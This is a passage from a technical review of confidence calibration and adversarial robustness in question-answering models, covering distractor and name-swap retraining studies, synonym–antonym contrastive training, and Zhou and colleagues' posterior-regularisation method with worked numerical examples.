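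Supervised fine-tuning made confidence thresholds much more useful. Xie and colleagues had models retrieve documents for TriviaQA questions only when their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's retrieval rate only from 25% to 31% of questions, because most of its confidence values were near 0 or 1. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the rate from 1.6% to about 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model retrieved documents for 58% of questions and gained 95% of the accuracy it would have gained by always retrieving them.

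Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues provide stronger evidence that something in later training harms calibration, because they compared versions of each model from before and after it. They calculated ECE from the probabilities of the answer options on MMLU. The average was 0.06 for the original models, 0.19 for the further-trained ones and 0.22 when the further-trained models also used the chat format. Accuracy rose by about five percentage points over the same steps. However, later training usually combines supervised and reward-based methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewards.

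### Confidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own. They showed each model the same question and answer, placing the answer either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message. On average, confidence in the model's "own" answer was 15.8 percentage points higher when measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 points higher when stated as a percentage and 26.8 points higher when expressed in phrases. The effect varied widely between models, with stated percentages rising by 35 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but by only 1.5 points for the largest Llama model.

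One proposal is to present the answer as the user's whenever a system needs a confidence estimate. In the reported test, this lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 to 0.26, depending on the method. But three quarters of the answers in that test were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have helped. The same change might make a model that is usually right under-confident.

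### How confidence varies with difficulty

Language models can be over-confident on average but under-confident on some tasks. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. But every model except the smallest was under-confident on SciQ, a set of science questions, and on SAT-EN, which has multiple-choice questions about a reading passage.

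The models were over-confident on harder sets, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where average accuracy was 58.6%. In another set, the models predicted how long a person would live. Their reported confidence that the prediction was within a year averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

People show the same pattern. It may arise because confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, so accuracy falls below confidence on hard questions and rises above it on easy ones. The SAT-EN result is a reason not to assume that reading-comprehension models are always over-confident, although that set contained only 173 usable questions and none had been altered to mislead a model.

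Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce over-confidence. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, models designed to reason before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. However, Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often stated confidence above 85% even when wrong, and became more over-confident when they reasoned for longer. These results are compatible because the first study compares different models, while the second varies how much each model reasons. Having a model look for flaws in its earlier reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

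### Confident errors when the evidence is hard to find

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on a task closer to office work. Six models answered 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, three times each. In the harder condition, the models had to search a folder themselves to find the necessary files among many irrelevant ones. Accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 80.5%. The models stated their confidence for 167 wrong answers, and for 120 of these (72%) it was at least 80 out of 100.

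The share of wrong answers that had a confidence of at least 80 depends heavily on the grading. The grading program rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Under a provisional rescoring, that share fell to about 50%, so many of the supposed confident errors were probably correct. Sánchez warns against quoting the original or the rescored figure without saying how the answers were scored.

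Even if the 72% figure is accurate, it doesn't prove that the models were over-confident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 900 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and 100 with a confidence of 0.5. It makes 90 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, so 64% of its errors were made with a confidence of 0.9.

Comparing confidence with accuracy is more informative. In the harder condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.4%, but the original grading marked only 81% of them correct. For Claude Fable 5's answers in the same range, average confidence was 93.5% and accuracy was 89%. These gaps are probably overstated too, since the accuracy figures come from the same grading program.

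### What happens to calibration when the input changes

Over-stability can make a model over-confident on altered questions even if it is well calibrated on ordinary ones, so calibration on an ordinary test is a poor guide to the model's confidence after a change in meaning. Suppose a model gives every response a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of ordinary questions. Someone then edits the questions so that the passage no longer answers them. The model correctly declines half of the edited questions and repeats its old answer to the rest, still at 0.9, so its accuracy on the edited questions is 50%. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by only 0.02 if 5% of a test consists of edited questions, but by 0.20 if half of it does.

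Kamath and colleagues' results support this. Their BERT model couldn't decline to answer, so they treated a question from SQuAD 2.0 as unanswerable whenever the model's confidence was below a threshold. Even with the best threshold, exact match was 53.1%, or 54.0% using the calibrator, compared with 48.9% for declining every question. Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 look much like answerable ones, whereas questions from unfamiliar datasets look different from SQuAD questions and tend to lower a model's confidence.

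Training on SQuAD 2.0 didn't help BERT decide when to abstain on the mixed datasets either, so detecting missing evidence and predicting a model's own errors seem to be largely separate skills.

*Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) suggests why confidence is such a poor guide to correctness here. It reported that a model assigned high confidence to spans of the right type even when the question's words didn't match the passage, probably because the model was trained only on passages that contain an answer.

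Changes that preserve meaning can also affect confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that small changes of this kind could make models change their answers and lower their average stated confidence by up to 30%. Most of the defences they tried didn't help or made the problem worse. But if a model is over-confident to begin with, a drop in confidence may bring it closer to the model's accuracy, even though the reason for the drop is a bad one.

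Paraphrases can also be used to estimate confidence. According to *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question improves calibration, and an answer to a new paraphrase is more informative than another answer to the same one. *Knowing More About Questions Can Help* (2021) gave paraphrases to a calibrator for reading-comprehension models. On SQuAD 2.0, paraphrases of the question helped more than paraphrases of the passage.

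Consistency across paraphrases is a weaker reason for confidence when a model is over-stable. A model that ignores the word "Canada" may give the same wrong answer, "New York", to every paraphrase of the Canada question, and so appear to deserve confidence.

*Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) includes a setting that could show how rewording affects calibration. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. This setting calibrates the method on questions as people wrote them and tests it on versions reworded by a language model. The usual guarantee assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it doesn't automatically hold after the rewording.

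Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested whether confidence follows meaning. Confidence had to stay the same when the instructions or the answer were only reworded, and to change when the answer's meaning changed. In a simulation, a method that always reported 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. A method that used the actual difficulty of each question but ignored the answer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. This second method would give "New York" and "Philadelphia" the same confidence as answers to the same question, so a method can score well on both measures without responding to meaning at all.

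Xia and colleagues then tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models. Most gave steady results across rewordings but had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings. This resembles over-stability, except that the unchanged output is the confidence. Requiring confidence to differ between such answers is too strict in some cases, because two different answers may both be wrong and deserve the same low confidence. They varied the instructions and answers but not the questions, so they didn't test how confidence responds when "America" in a question becomes "Canada".

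None of these studies reports calibration separately for meaning-changing and meaning-preserving versions of the same reading-comprehension questions, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure calibration in their experiment. Separate figures are necessary because under-confidence on one kind of question can cancel over-confidence on the other. If a model's confidence is always 0.7 and it gets 90% of the meaning-preserving versions right but only 50% of the meaning-changing ones, its ECE is 0 on an equal mixture but 0.20 on each kind separately.

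## Experiments that retrain models on altered examples

The obvious way to fix either failure is to add altered examples, with their correct answers, to the training data. This requires no change to the model's design, so imposing linguistic knowledge on a model's answers is only worthwhile if it works better. Retraining usually improves the score on the kind of alteration used in training, but it is harder to tell whether the model's comprehension has improved or it has only learned to detect the alteration.

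### Retraining on AddSent

In 2017, Jia and Liang trained one copy of BiDAF on the original passages and another on both the original and altered passages. The altered passages contained distractor sentences that their program produced. They left these sentences uncorrected because paying crowdworkers to correct one for every training question would have cost too much. They tested both copies on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor at the start of the passage instead of the end and uses different wrong answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean" for a person. The table gives the F1 scores.

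| Test | Trained on original passages | Trained on original and altered passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

Retraining nearly solved AddSent but barely helped with AddSentMod. Jia and Liang concluded that the model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the stock wrong answers. AddSentMod changes both the position of the added sentence and the wrong answers, so the result doesn't show which habit mattered more. A later training set, AddSentDiverse, varies both and was combined with features from WordNet.

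Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used retraining to find out why a test is difficult. They trained an existing model further on a small number of examples from the difficult test. If the model now does well on both the difficult and the ordinary test, the original training data probably lacked variety. If neither score changes, the weakness is probably in the model. If the ordinary score falls, this suggests that the two datasets conflict in some way.

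Retraining BiDAF on 400 examples with AddSent's distractors closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but its performance on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by 7%. QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues also suspected that the models were exploiting the distractor's fixed position. A model that learned to ignore the last sentence would avoid the distractor, but it would miss answers that appear there in ordinary passages. Jia and Liang's model lost only 0.7 points on ordinary questions, probably because its training still included ordinary passages.

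In *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, Chen and Tanrikulu (2024) built a test that removes the position cue by shuffling the sentences in each passage. The shuffled passages still contain the stock wrong answers, and shuffling can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. Their method trains on the distractor examples for which a model's F1 varies most during training. They report significant gains on the full set of adversarial examples, with little loss elsewhere. But the training examples came from that same set, so a test on all of it would include questions the model had already seen.

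### Near-equal scores with and without distractors

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) report the best result on AddSent here, in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*. They trained ELECTRA models, which are similar to BERT, on ordinary SQuAD questions mixed with AddSent examples in different proportions. The table gives exact match scores for the small version (14 million parameters).

| Share of AddSent examples in the mixture | AddSent | Ordinary SQuAD |
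|---|---|---|
| no adversarial training | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| 10% | 64.78 | 63.54 |
| 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| 30% | 50.90 | 50.19 |
| 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |

When altered examples made up more than 20% of the training data, both scores collapsed. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh argue that the model was too small to learn both kinds of example and overfitted to the distractors. But overfitting to AddSent wouldn't obviously lower the AddSent score as well. A shortage of training data may also have contributed. They had 1,779 altered training examples, so unless they repeated some, a half-and-half mixture would contain fewer than 4,000 examples, compared with nearly 9,000 for the 80–20 mixture. Adding 715 new altered examples raised both scores for the half-and-half mixture by about seven points, which fits this explanation.

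The 110-million-parameter version showed no trade-off with 20% AddSent examples. Its score rose from 68.90 to 88.43 on AddSent and from 85.46 to 89.97 on ordinary questions. The paper reports no other proportion for this model, so the results don't show whether a higher one would also cause a collapse.

They then added entity-aware contrastive training, which teaches the model to prefer the right answer to other names, dates or numbers of the same type. A program finds up to five such rivals in the passage. If $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the model's score for the right span and $S_i$ its score for rival *i*, the extra loss is

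$$-\log \frac{e^{S_{\text{correct}}}}{e^{S_{\text{correct}}} + \sum_i e^{S_i}}$$

The loss is small only if the right answer scores clearly higher than competing answers, so a model can't minimize it by finding just any date for a "when" question. The larger model, trained with this loss and the ordinary one weighted equally, reached 89.89 on AddSent and 90.73 on ordinary questions.

These scores may be inflated by overlap between the training and test data. Hugging Face's description of the public copy of AddSent, *squad adversarial*, lists 3,560 items, including several versions of the same question with different distractors. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't explain how they split these items. Their scores after retraining match whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,780, half the total (1,600 correct answers gives 89.89%), so they probably trained on one half and tested on the other.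 If they split the items at random, many test questions would have had another version in the training half, with the same answer and almost the same passage; splitting by article would have avoided this overlap.

After training on the 80–20 mixture, the small model did better on AddSent than on ordinary questions. This is somewhat suspicious, because an added distractor should make a passage harder. Overlap could explain the result, but the model may also have learned to ignore the last sentence.

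The ordinary test has a similar problem. Hugging Face lists the SQuAD development set as the source of AddSent's passages, and the study also used that set to measure ordinary performance. The paper reports training on 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, exactly the number of questions in the SQuAD 1.1 development set. The figure may be a mistake, but if those were the development questions, the model was tested on its own training data.

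Even without any overlap, the study covers only one kind of alteration. As Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh acknowledge, it doesn't show whether the results extend to paraphrases, so we don't know whether the training made the model more or less over-sensitive.

### Training on questions with swapped names

Welbl and colleagues retrained BERT on SQuAD 2.0 questions in which they had swapped names, with "no answer" as the correct response. They added the loss on these questions to the ordinary loss, at a quarter of the weight. For data augmentation, they chose the swaps at random. For adversarial training, they searched for swaps that made the current model repeat its original answer with higher probability, repeating the search as the model changed.

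The first two rows of the table show how often a search with 256 candidates still found such a swap. The other rows show performance on ordinary SQuAD 2.0 questions.

| | Original BERT | Data augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search success, same pool of names as in training | 54.7% | 18.9% | 28.3% |
| Search success, new names | 51.7% | 20.7% | 23.8% |
| F1, answerable questions | 77.1 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
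| F1, unanswerable questions | 76.0 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| F1, all questions | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.7 |

Both defences greatly reduced over-stability, including on names outside the training pool. Data augmentation with random swaps worked better than adversarial training with swaps chosen to fool the model, perhaps because adversarial training overfitted to its own search. A more thorough search found more errors after data augmentation, succeeding on 18.9% of questions with 256 candidates, compared with 4.5% with 32. Against RoBERTa without either defence, the search succeeded on 34.5% of questions with 256 candidates, so a better base model also reduced the problem considerably.

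Data augmentation improved performance on unanswerable questions by 4.7 points but lowered it on answerable ones by 4.9, a drop that the overall F1 score doesn't show. Both changes are what we would expect if the model had become more likely to decline to answer. The drop did not occur on NewsQA, a dataset of questions about news articles. There, data augmentation lowered the search's success rate from 37.3% to 20.8%, while F1 on answerable questions rose slightly, from 53.1 to 53.6.

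Some of the "no answer" labels were probably also wrong, since 5% of the successful name swaps that Welbl and colleagues inspected left the right answer unchanged. Such examples teach a model to decline questions it should answer.

The AddSent results are better evidence that the model had learned something general. None of the added training examples contained a distracting sentence, but data augmentation still raised BERT's F1 from 66.0 to 70.3 on AddSent and from 74.9 to 76.5 on AddOneSent. These gains are much smaller than the 35.6 points that Jia and Liang got by training on AddSent itself, but they can't come from memorising the distractor's position or stock answers. They also can't come from declining to answer more often, since all these questions have answers.

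Welbl and colleagues also tested whether the training makes a model less reliant on shortcuts. They trained a smaller BERT only on passages containing a single candidate of the right type, such as one number for a "how many" question, so the model could learn to pick the only number without reading the rest of the question. The test passages contained several candidates. They also trained a control model on a mixture of both kinds of passage. The table gives F1 scores.

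| Type of answer | Biased training | Biased training with data augmentation | Control without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 63.1 | 66.6 | 78.1 |
| Date | 58.2 | 65.6 | 81.7 |
| Number | 48.0 | 58.9 | 80.5 |

Training on altered questions helped because swapping a name in the question made the only number in the passage a wrong answer. The largest gain, 10.9 points for numbers, closes only about a third of the gap to the control. When Welbl and colleagues repeated the experiment with the data divided differently, they found a similar gain for numbers, from 54.5 to 64.5, but almost none for people, from 72.5 to 72.8.

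### Lowering confidence without new examples

Two common changes to the training loss make a model less confident without any altered questions. In label smoothing, if the target for the right answer is 0.9, the other candidates share the remaining 0.1. Entropy regularisation keeps the target at 1 but rewards the model for spreading its probability. The loss becomes

$$-\log p_{\text{correct}} - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

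The entropy $H(p)$ is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally probable, and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward.

Both methods discourage probabilities close to 1, but neither teaches a model which changes of wording matter, so a model could still rank "New York" first on the Canada question. Feng and colleagues rewarded high entropy only on questions from which they had deleted words, so their method did use altered examples.

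### Training on synonyms and antonyms together

Welbl and colleagues tried to reduce over-stability but didn't measure over-sensitivity. Chen and colleagues measured both failures, but not in reading comprehension. Their two main tasks, natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and paraphrase identification (spotting duplicate questions), don't involve searching a passage for an answer.

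Training a model to ignore synonym substitutions made it less over-sensitive but more over-stable, both in natural language inference and elsewhere. In detecting duplicate questions, synonym-only training lowered the success rate of synonym attacks against BERT from 21% to 5% but raised the success rate of antonym attacks from 45% to 50%. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off on two other datasets. The trade-off was larger when they trained in smaller batches, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the synonym examples. When they added or removed "not" instead of using antonyms, the trade-off appeared for duplicate questions but wasn't significant for natural language inference.

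Their remedy, balanced adversarial training, changes the distances between a model's representations of sentences. Write $x$ for the original input, $x_s$ for a version with synonyms and $x_a$ for a version with an antonym. With $d$ for the distance between two representations, one form of the method adds this loss to the ordinary one:

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\bigr)$$

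The first term pulls the synonym version towards the original. The second pushes the antonym version until it is at least a margin $m$ from the original. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each term. This kind of loss is called contrastive because it trains a model by comparing examples that should be close with examples that should be far apart.

In the invented example, the paraphrase about the nineties is at a distance of 0.9 from the original New York question, and the question about Canada is at 0.2. With a margin of 1 and both weights set to 1, the loss is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. If training moved the paraphrase to 0.2 and the Canada question to 0.9, the loss would be 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A threshold between those distances could then separate the two questions, which was impossible before.

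A second form, the triplet loss, compares the two distances directly:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\bigr)$$

Chen and colleagues used a margin of 1 and distances between 0 and 1. With these settings and equal weights, the two losses are identical. The table gives the success rates of attacks (lower is better) on models trained in the ordinary way, on synonyms only, and with the triplet loss.

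| Task and model | Attack | Ordinary training | Synonyms only | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, BERT | synonym | 37% | 11% | 26% |
| | antonym | 57% | 63% | 34% |
| Inference, RoBERTa | synonym | 31% | 10% | 28% |
| | antonym | 56% | 67% | 33% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | synonym | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| | antonym | 45% | 50% | 16% |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | synonym | 19% | 5% | 17% |
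| | antonym | 41% | 46% | 13% |

Balanced training reduced both over-confidence and over-sensitivity in every case, and accuracy on ordinary examples stayed within one percentage point of that achieved by ordinary training. But it helped much more with antonyms than with synonyms, and synonym-only training was still clearly better against synonym attacks.

The training and test substitutions also came from the same sources, with synonyms taken from GloVe neighbours and antonyms from WordNet. The results therefore don't show how the models would handle a reworded phrase like "the nineties of the 18th century", or a change between words that aren't antonyms, such as "America" to "Canada". Applying the method to reading comprehension would also require deciding how each substitution affects the right answer. Changing "largest" to "smallest" might make a question unanswerable or make another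 part of the passage the answer.

### Repairing one failure at the expense of the other

Chen and colleagues give the clearest evidence that retraining can reduce one failure while increasing the other. Their synonym-only training didn't lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary examples, so testing on those alone would have missed the increase. Testing only on synonyms would have been even more misleading, because it would have shown only the improvement.

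The reading-comprehension studies that retrained models on AddSent and swapped names don't rule out this possibility. After Welbl and colleagues' training, a model might give no answer when "the U.S." replaces "America", because nearly every changed name in its training made the question unanswerable. The loss of 4.9 points on answerable questions is consistent with this, but those questions weren't paraphrases of ones the model had answered correctly. A more direct test would be to train a model on one kind of alteration and evaluate it on the other.

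In newer work too, training against one kind of alteration often fails to protect against another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training against word swaps didn't reliably protect them against inserted content. Training on inserted content did, but usually gave less protection against word swaps. Training on paraphrases had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes made ranking models less robust. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that a defence against one class of attack sometimes increases vulnerability to others.

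The fairest comparison for a method that uses linguistic knowledge is with a model retrained on a balance of both kinds of altered question. Beating a model trained only on ordinary questions, or on only one kind of altered question, isn't enough. Even the model retrained on both kinds may have learned from WordNet indirectly, as Chen and colleagues' model did through WordNet's antonyms.

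## How linguistic constraints are imposed on a model's answers

Retraining gives a model the right answers to altered questions, from which it must infer what the alterations have in common. Zhou and colleagues retrain too, but they also use WordNet and ConceptNet to adjust the model's output probabilities. For each candidate answer, they compare the question with the sentence containing the answer and score how well the two agree. A positive score raises the answer's probability and a negative score lowers it. They described the method in 2019 and published a journal version in 2020.

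### Finding and labelling pairs

The comparison starts with two free text-processing toolkits, NLTK and spaCy. They split the question and the sentence into words, label each word's part of speech and recognise entities such as people, places and dates. Zhou and colleagues then sort the words into three groups:

- the entity set holds every word that spaCy gives an entity type;
- the word set holds adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases, which they form by joining neighbouring nouns, as in "train station";
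- the verb sequence holds all the verbs in their original order.

They discard pronouns, particles, cardinal numbers and a few other kinds of word. They then pair every entity in the question with every entity in the sentence, and do the same for the word sets. Each pair goes through the following tests in order.

| Test | Result if the pair meets it |
|---|---|
| The parts of speech or entity types differ, as with "hot" and "city" | discard the pair |
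| The 10-word windows around the two items have fewer than three words in common | discard the pair |
| The items are identical, are synonyms in WordNet, or have a ConceptNet link such as "IsA" or "RelatedTo" | equivalent (+1) |
| Both are entities, and the initials of one match the other, as with "U.S." | equivalent (+1) |
| They differ by a negative prefix, as with "possible" and "impossible" | different (−1) |
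| They are antonyms in WordNet or have a ConceptNet link that begins with "Not" | different (−1) |
| Both are entities, and no earlier test has labelled them equivalent | different (−1) |

A pair of ordinary words that meets none of these tests gets no label and presumably drops out of the calculation.

The last rule separates "Canada" from "America", but it relies heavily on the databases. It would also mark "Tesla" and "Nikola Tesla" as different people unless WordNet or ConceptNet connected them, which would count against a sentence that may well contain the answer. The rule could also fail on the paraphrase "the nineties of the 18th century". If the toolkit extracts only "nineties", ConceptNet links it to "1790s". If the toolkit extracts the whole phrase as one date, ConceptNet probably has no matching entry, and the rule would then label the pair "different".

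The window test could also remove pairs that the method needs. The 1780s question and the sentence about Philadelphia share only "the", "in" and "1780s". Zhou and colleagues don't specify whether common words like "the" count. If common words don't count, the test discards every pair from the sentence with the right answer.

### Two doubtful rules

"RelatedTo" is the vaguest link in ConceptNet. It records only that two terms are connected in some way, which is true of many opposites and of many things that people confuse. A "RelatedTo" link between "Canada" and "America" would be enough for the method to label them equivalent, reinforcing the mistake it was designed to correct. The method also tests for this link before it tests for antonyms, so antonyms with a "RelatedTo" link get +1. Testing for antonyms first would avoid this second problem, but "Canada" and "America" aren't antonyms,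 so solving the first would require removing "RelatedTo" altogether.

The rule about cardinal numbers is harder to interpret. Dates often distinguish an altered question from the original, and a part-of-speech tagger labels a year such as 1949 as a cardinal number. If the program discards such numbers at the start, a question about 1949 and a sentence about 1950 produce no pair of dates, so the entity comparison can't detect the difference. Yet Zhou and colleagues use "1949" and "America" as their example of a pair that the program discards later because the types differ, so it must have kept "1949" at the start. Their main example also depends on comparing 1780s with 1790s, though a tagger might label a decade as a plural noun. The program they ran probably kept numbers that spaCy had labelled as dates, and a rebuilt version should do the same.

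### From pairs to a score

The entity constraint adds up the labels of the entity pairs, giving more weight to some than to others. For a question $x$ and a candidate answer $y$, it is

$$f_1(x, y) = \sum_k \alpha_k\, \mu_k,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the label of pair $k$, either +1 or −1, and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The lexical constraint $f_2$ has the same form but uses the word pairs.

A small attention network computes the weights. It multiplies word vectors by a trainable 300-by-300 matrix to score each word of the question against all the words of the sentence, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1 over the question. The network weights the words of the sentence in the same way. The weight of a pair is the sum of the weights of its words in the question and in the sentence.

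Here are the entity pairs for the question about the 1780s, with invented weights.

| Candidate answer | Pair (question, sentence) | Label | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | America, America | +1 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| New York | 1780s, 1790s | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Philadelphia | America, U.S. | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Philadelphia | 1780s, 1780s | +1 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

New York gets −0.6 and Philadelphia gets +1.

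The table follows Zhou and colleagues in listing only two pairs for the New York sentence, but their rules should produce another. "America" in the question and "New York" in the sentence are both places, so they pass the type test and get −1 unless ConceptNet links them. This false mismatch has the same question-side weight as the true match between "America" and "America", so those weights cancel, leaving the sentence-side weight of "America" minus that of "New York". The network therefore has to learn to give the answer less weight than the words around it. The same difficulty arises whenever a question contains something of the same type as its answer.

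The predicate constraint compares verbs. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a question about who discovered the plague bacterium and a sentence about what caused the Black Death. Verb sequences are hard to label as equivalent or different by rule, so a network judges them. An LSTM, a kind of network that reads words one after another, turns each verb sequence into a list of 100 numbers. Write $u_i$ for number $i$ in the question's list and $v_i$ for number $i$ in the sentence's. The constraint is

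$$f_3(x, y) = \tanh\Bigl(b + \sum_{i=1}^{100} \bigl(a_i u_i + c_i v_i + d_i (u_i - v_i) + g_i u_i v_i\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Training sets the constant $b$ and the 400 weights $a_i$, $c_i$, $d_i$ and $g_i$. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. This constraint doesn't use WordNet or ConceptNet, so any information it adds about verbs must come from word vectors and training examples. When the base model is BERT, even the constraint networks' word vectors start out random.

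All three constraints depend on the question and the sentence containing the answer, but not on which words in that sentence the model selects. Two candidate answers in the same sentence, such as "New York" and "the largest city", therefore get the same score, and their relative probabilities don't change. The method can move the answer to a different sentence, but it can't correct a model that chooses the wrong name within the right sentence. It needs only one score per sentence, however many spans the sentence contains.

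*Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering* (2023) used sentence-level constraints for models that mark spans. Language models that write out their answers don't mark a sentence, so for these the paper compared each generated token with the event that answers the question, then added a reward or a penalty.

### Where the method comes from

Zhou and colleagues combine these scores with the base model's probabilities by posterior regularisation, where the "posterior" is the model's distribution over answers once it has seen the input. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues developed the technique in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010) for learning with few or no labelled examples. One of their examples is a program that learns to label nouns and verbs from raw text. We may know that every sentence should have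 a verb, but this is hard to build into a model that only considers neighbouring words. They instead find the distribution over labellings that is closest to the model's own and in which the expected number of verbs in a sentence is at least one. Because this expected number is an average over possible labellings, a labelling without a verb can keep some probability.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, adapted this to neural networks. One of their rules was that in a sentence like "A but B", the opinion in B usually decides whether the whole sentence is positive or negative. The rules were fixed, and people set the weight of each one. Later that year, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge*, let the rules contain trainable parts and learned the rules' weights from data. Zhou and colleagues build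 on this version.

### Deriving the adjusted distribution

Let $p(y)$ be the base model's probability for answer $y$, and let $s(y)$ be the answer's total score,

$$s(y) = C\sum_l \lambda_l f_l(x, y).$$

Each constraint $l$ has a weight $\lambda_l$, which is the same for every question, and $C$ sets the strength of all the constraints together. The aim is a distribution $q$ that favours high scores but stays close to $p$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness:

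$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In their second paper, Hu and colleagues choose the $q$ that minimizes

$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \sum_y q(y)\,s(y).$$

To find it, define

$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{s(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{s(y)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $s(y) = \log q^*(y) - \log p(y) + \log Z$. If we put this into the expression to be minimized, the terms in $p$ cancel and leave

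$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*) - \log Z.$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first reaches its minimum of 0 when $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the answer, and it's easy to compute by multiplying each probability by $e$ to the power of its score, then dividing by the sum of the results.

If we set both $C$ and the entity weight to 1 and leave out the other two constraints, the scores above change a hypothetical base model's answer to the 1780s question.

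| | New York | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Base probability $p$ | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Score $s$ | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Factor $e^s$ | 0.549 | 2.718 |
| $p \times e^s$ | 0.384 | 0.815 |
| Adjusted probability $q^*$ | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The base model gave New York 7 to 3 odds over Philadelphia. Philadelphia overtakes New York if the gap between their scores exceeds the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The gap here is 1.6, so Philadelphia ranks higher.

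Zhou and colleagues instead write the objective with slack variables, which measure how far the distribution violates each constraint, and add $C$ times the total slack as a penalty. This leads to the same formula only if slack can be negative, so that exceeding a constraint is rewarded. Slack usually can't go below zero, in which case the penalty vanishes once the average score under $q$ reaches 0. In the example, this happens at probabilities of 0.625 for New York and 0.375 for Philadelphia, so the wrong answer would still be more probable.

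In their first paper, Hu and colleagues could keep slack at or above zero because a logic rule can be at most fully true, which leaves nothing to reward. The scores in the reading-comprehension method can be positive, so a program that followed the written objective with nonnegative slack would behave differently from one that used the formula. The formula is the better choice for rebuilding the method, and Zhou and colleagues' algorithm uses it too.

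### Declining to answer

If every candidate has the same score, the factor $e^s$ appears in the numerator and in every term of $Z$, so it cancels and the probabilities don't change. In the Canada question, "Canada" conflicts with "America" in one sentence and "U.S." in the other, so both candidates should get low scores. But lowering both by the same factor has no effect unless there is another candidate whose probability can rise.

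That candidate has to be "no answer". Zhou and colleagues add an extra position to the passage for it, as Levy and colleagues did, and in their illustration the corrected model returns "no answer" for the Canada question. But the constraints score the sentence that contains an answer, and this position isn't in a sentence. The 2019 version doesn't give it a score. The table uses invented base probabilities and a score of −1 for both cities to show how much the result depends on the score chosen for "no answer".

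| | New York | Philadelphia | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted, "no answer" scored −1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Adjusted, "no answer" scored 0 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Zero seems the natural choice, because agreement with the question then raises a sentence's score relative to "no answer", and conflict lowers it. It would also make labelling errors more harmful. If the program wrongly marked "Tesla" and "Nikola Tesla" as different, the model could decline a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

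### Training the model and the constraints together

The base model, the constraint networks and the constraint weights all need training. Zhou and colleagues adapt a procedure called mutual distillation from Hu and colleagues' second paper. In this procedure, the model and the constraints learn from each other.

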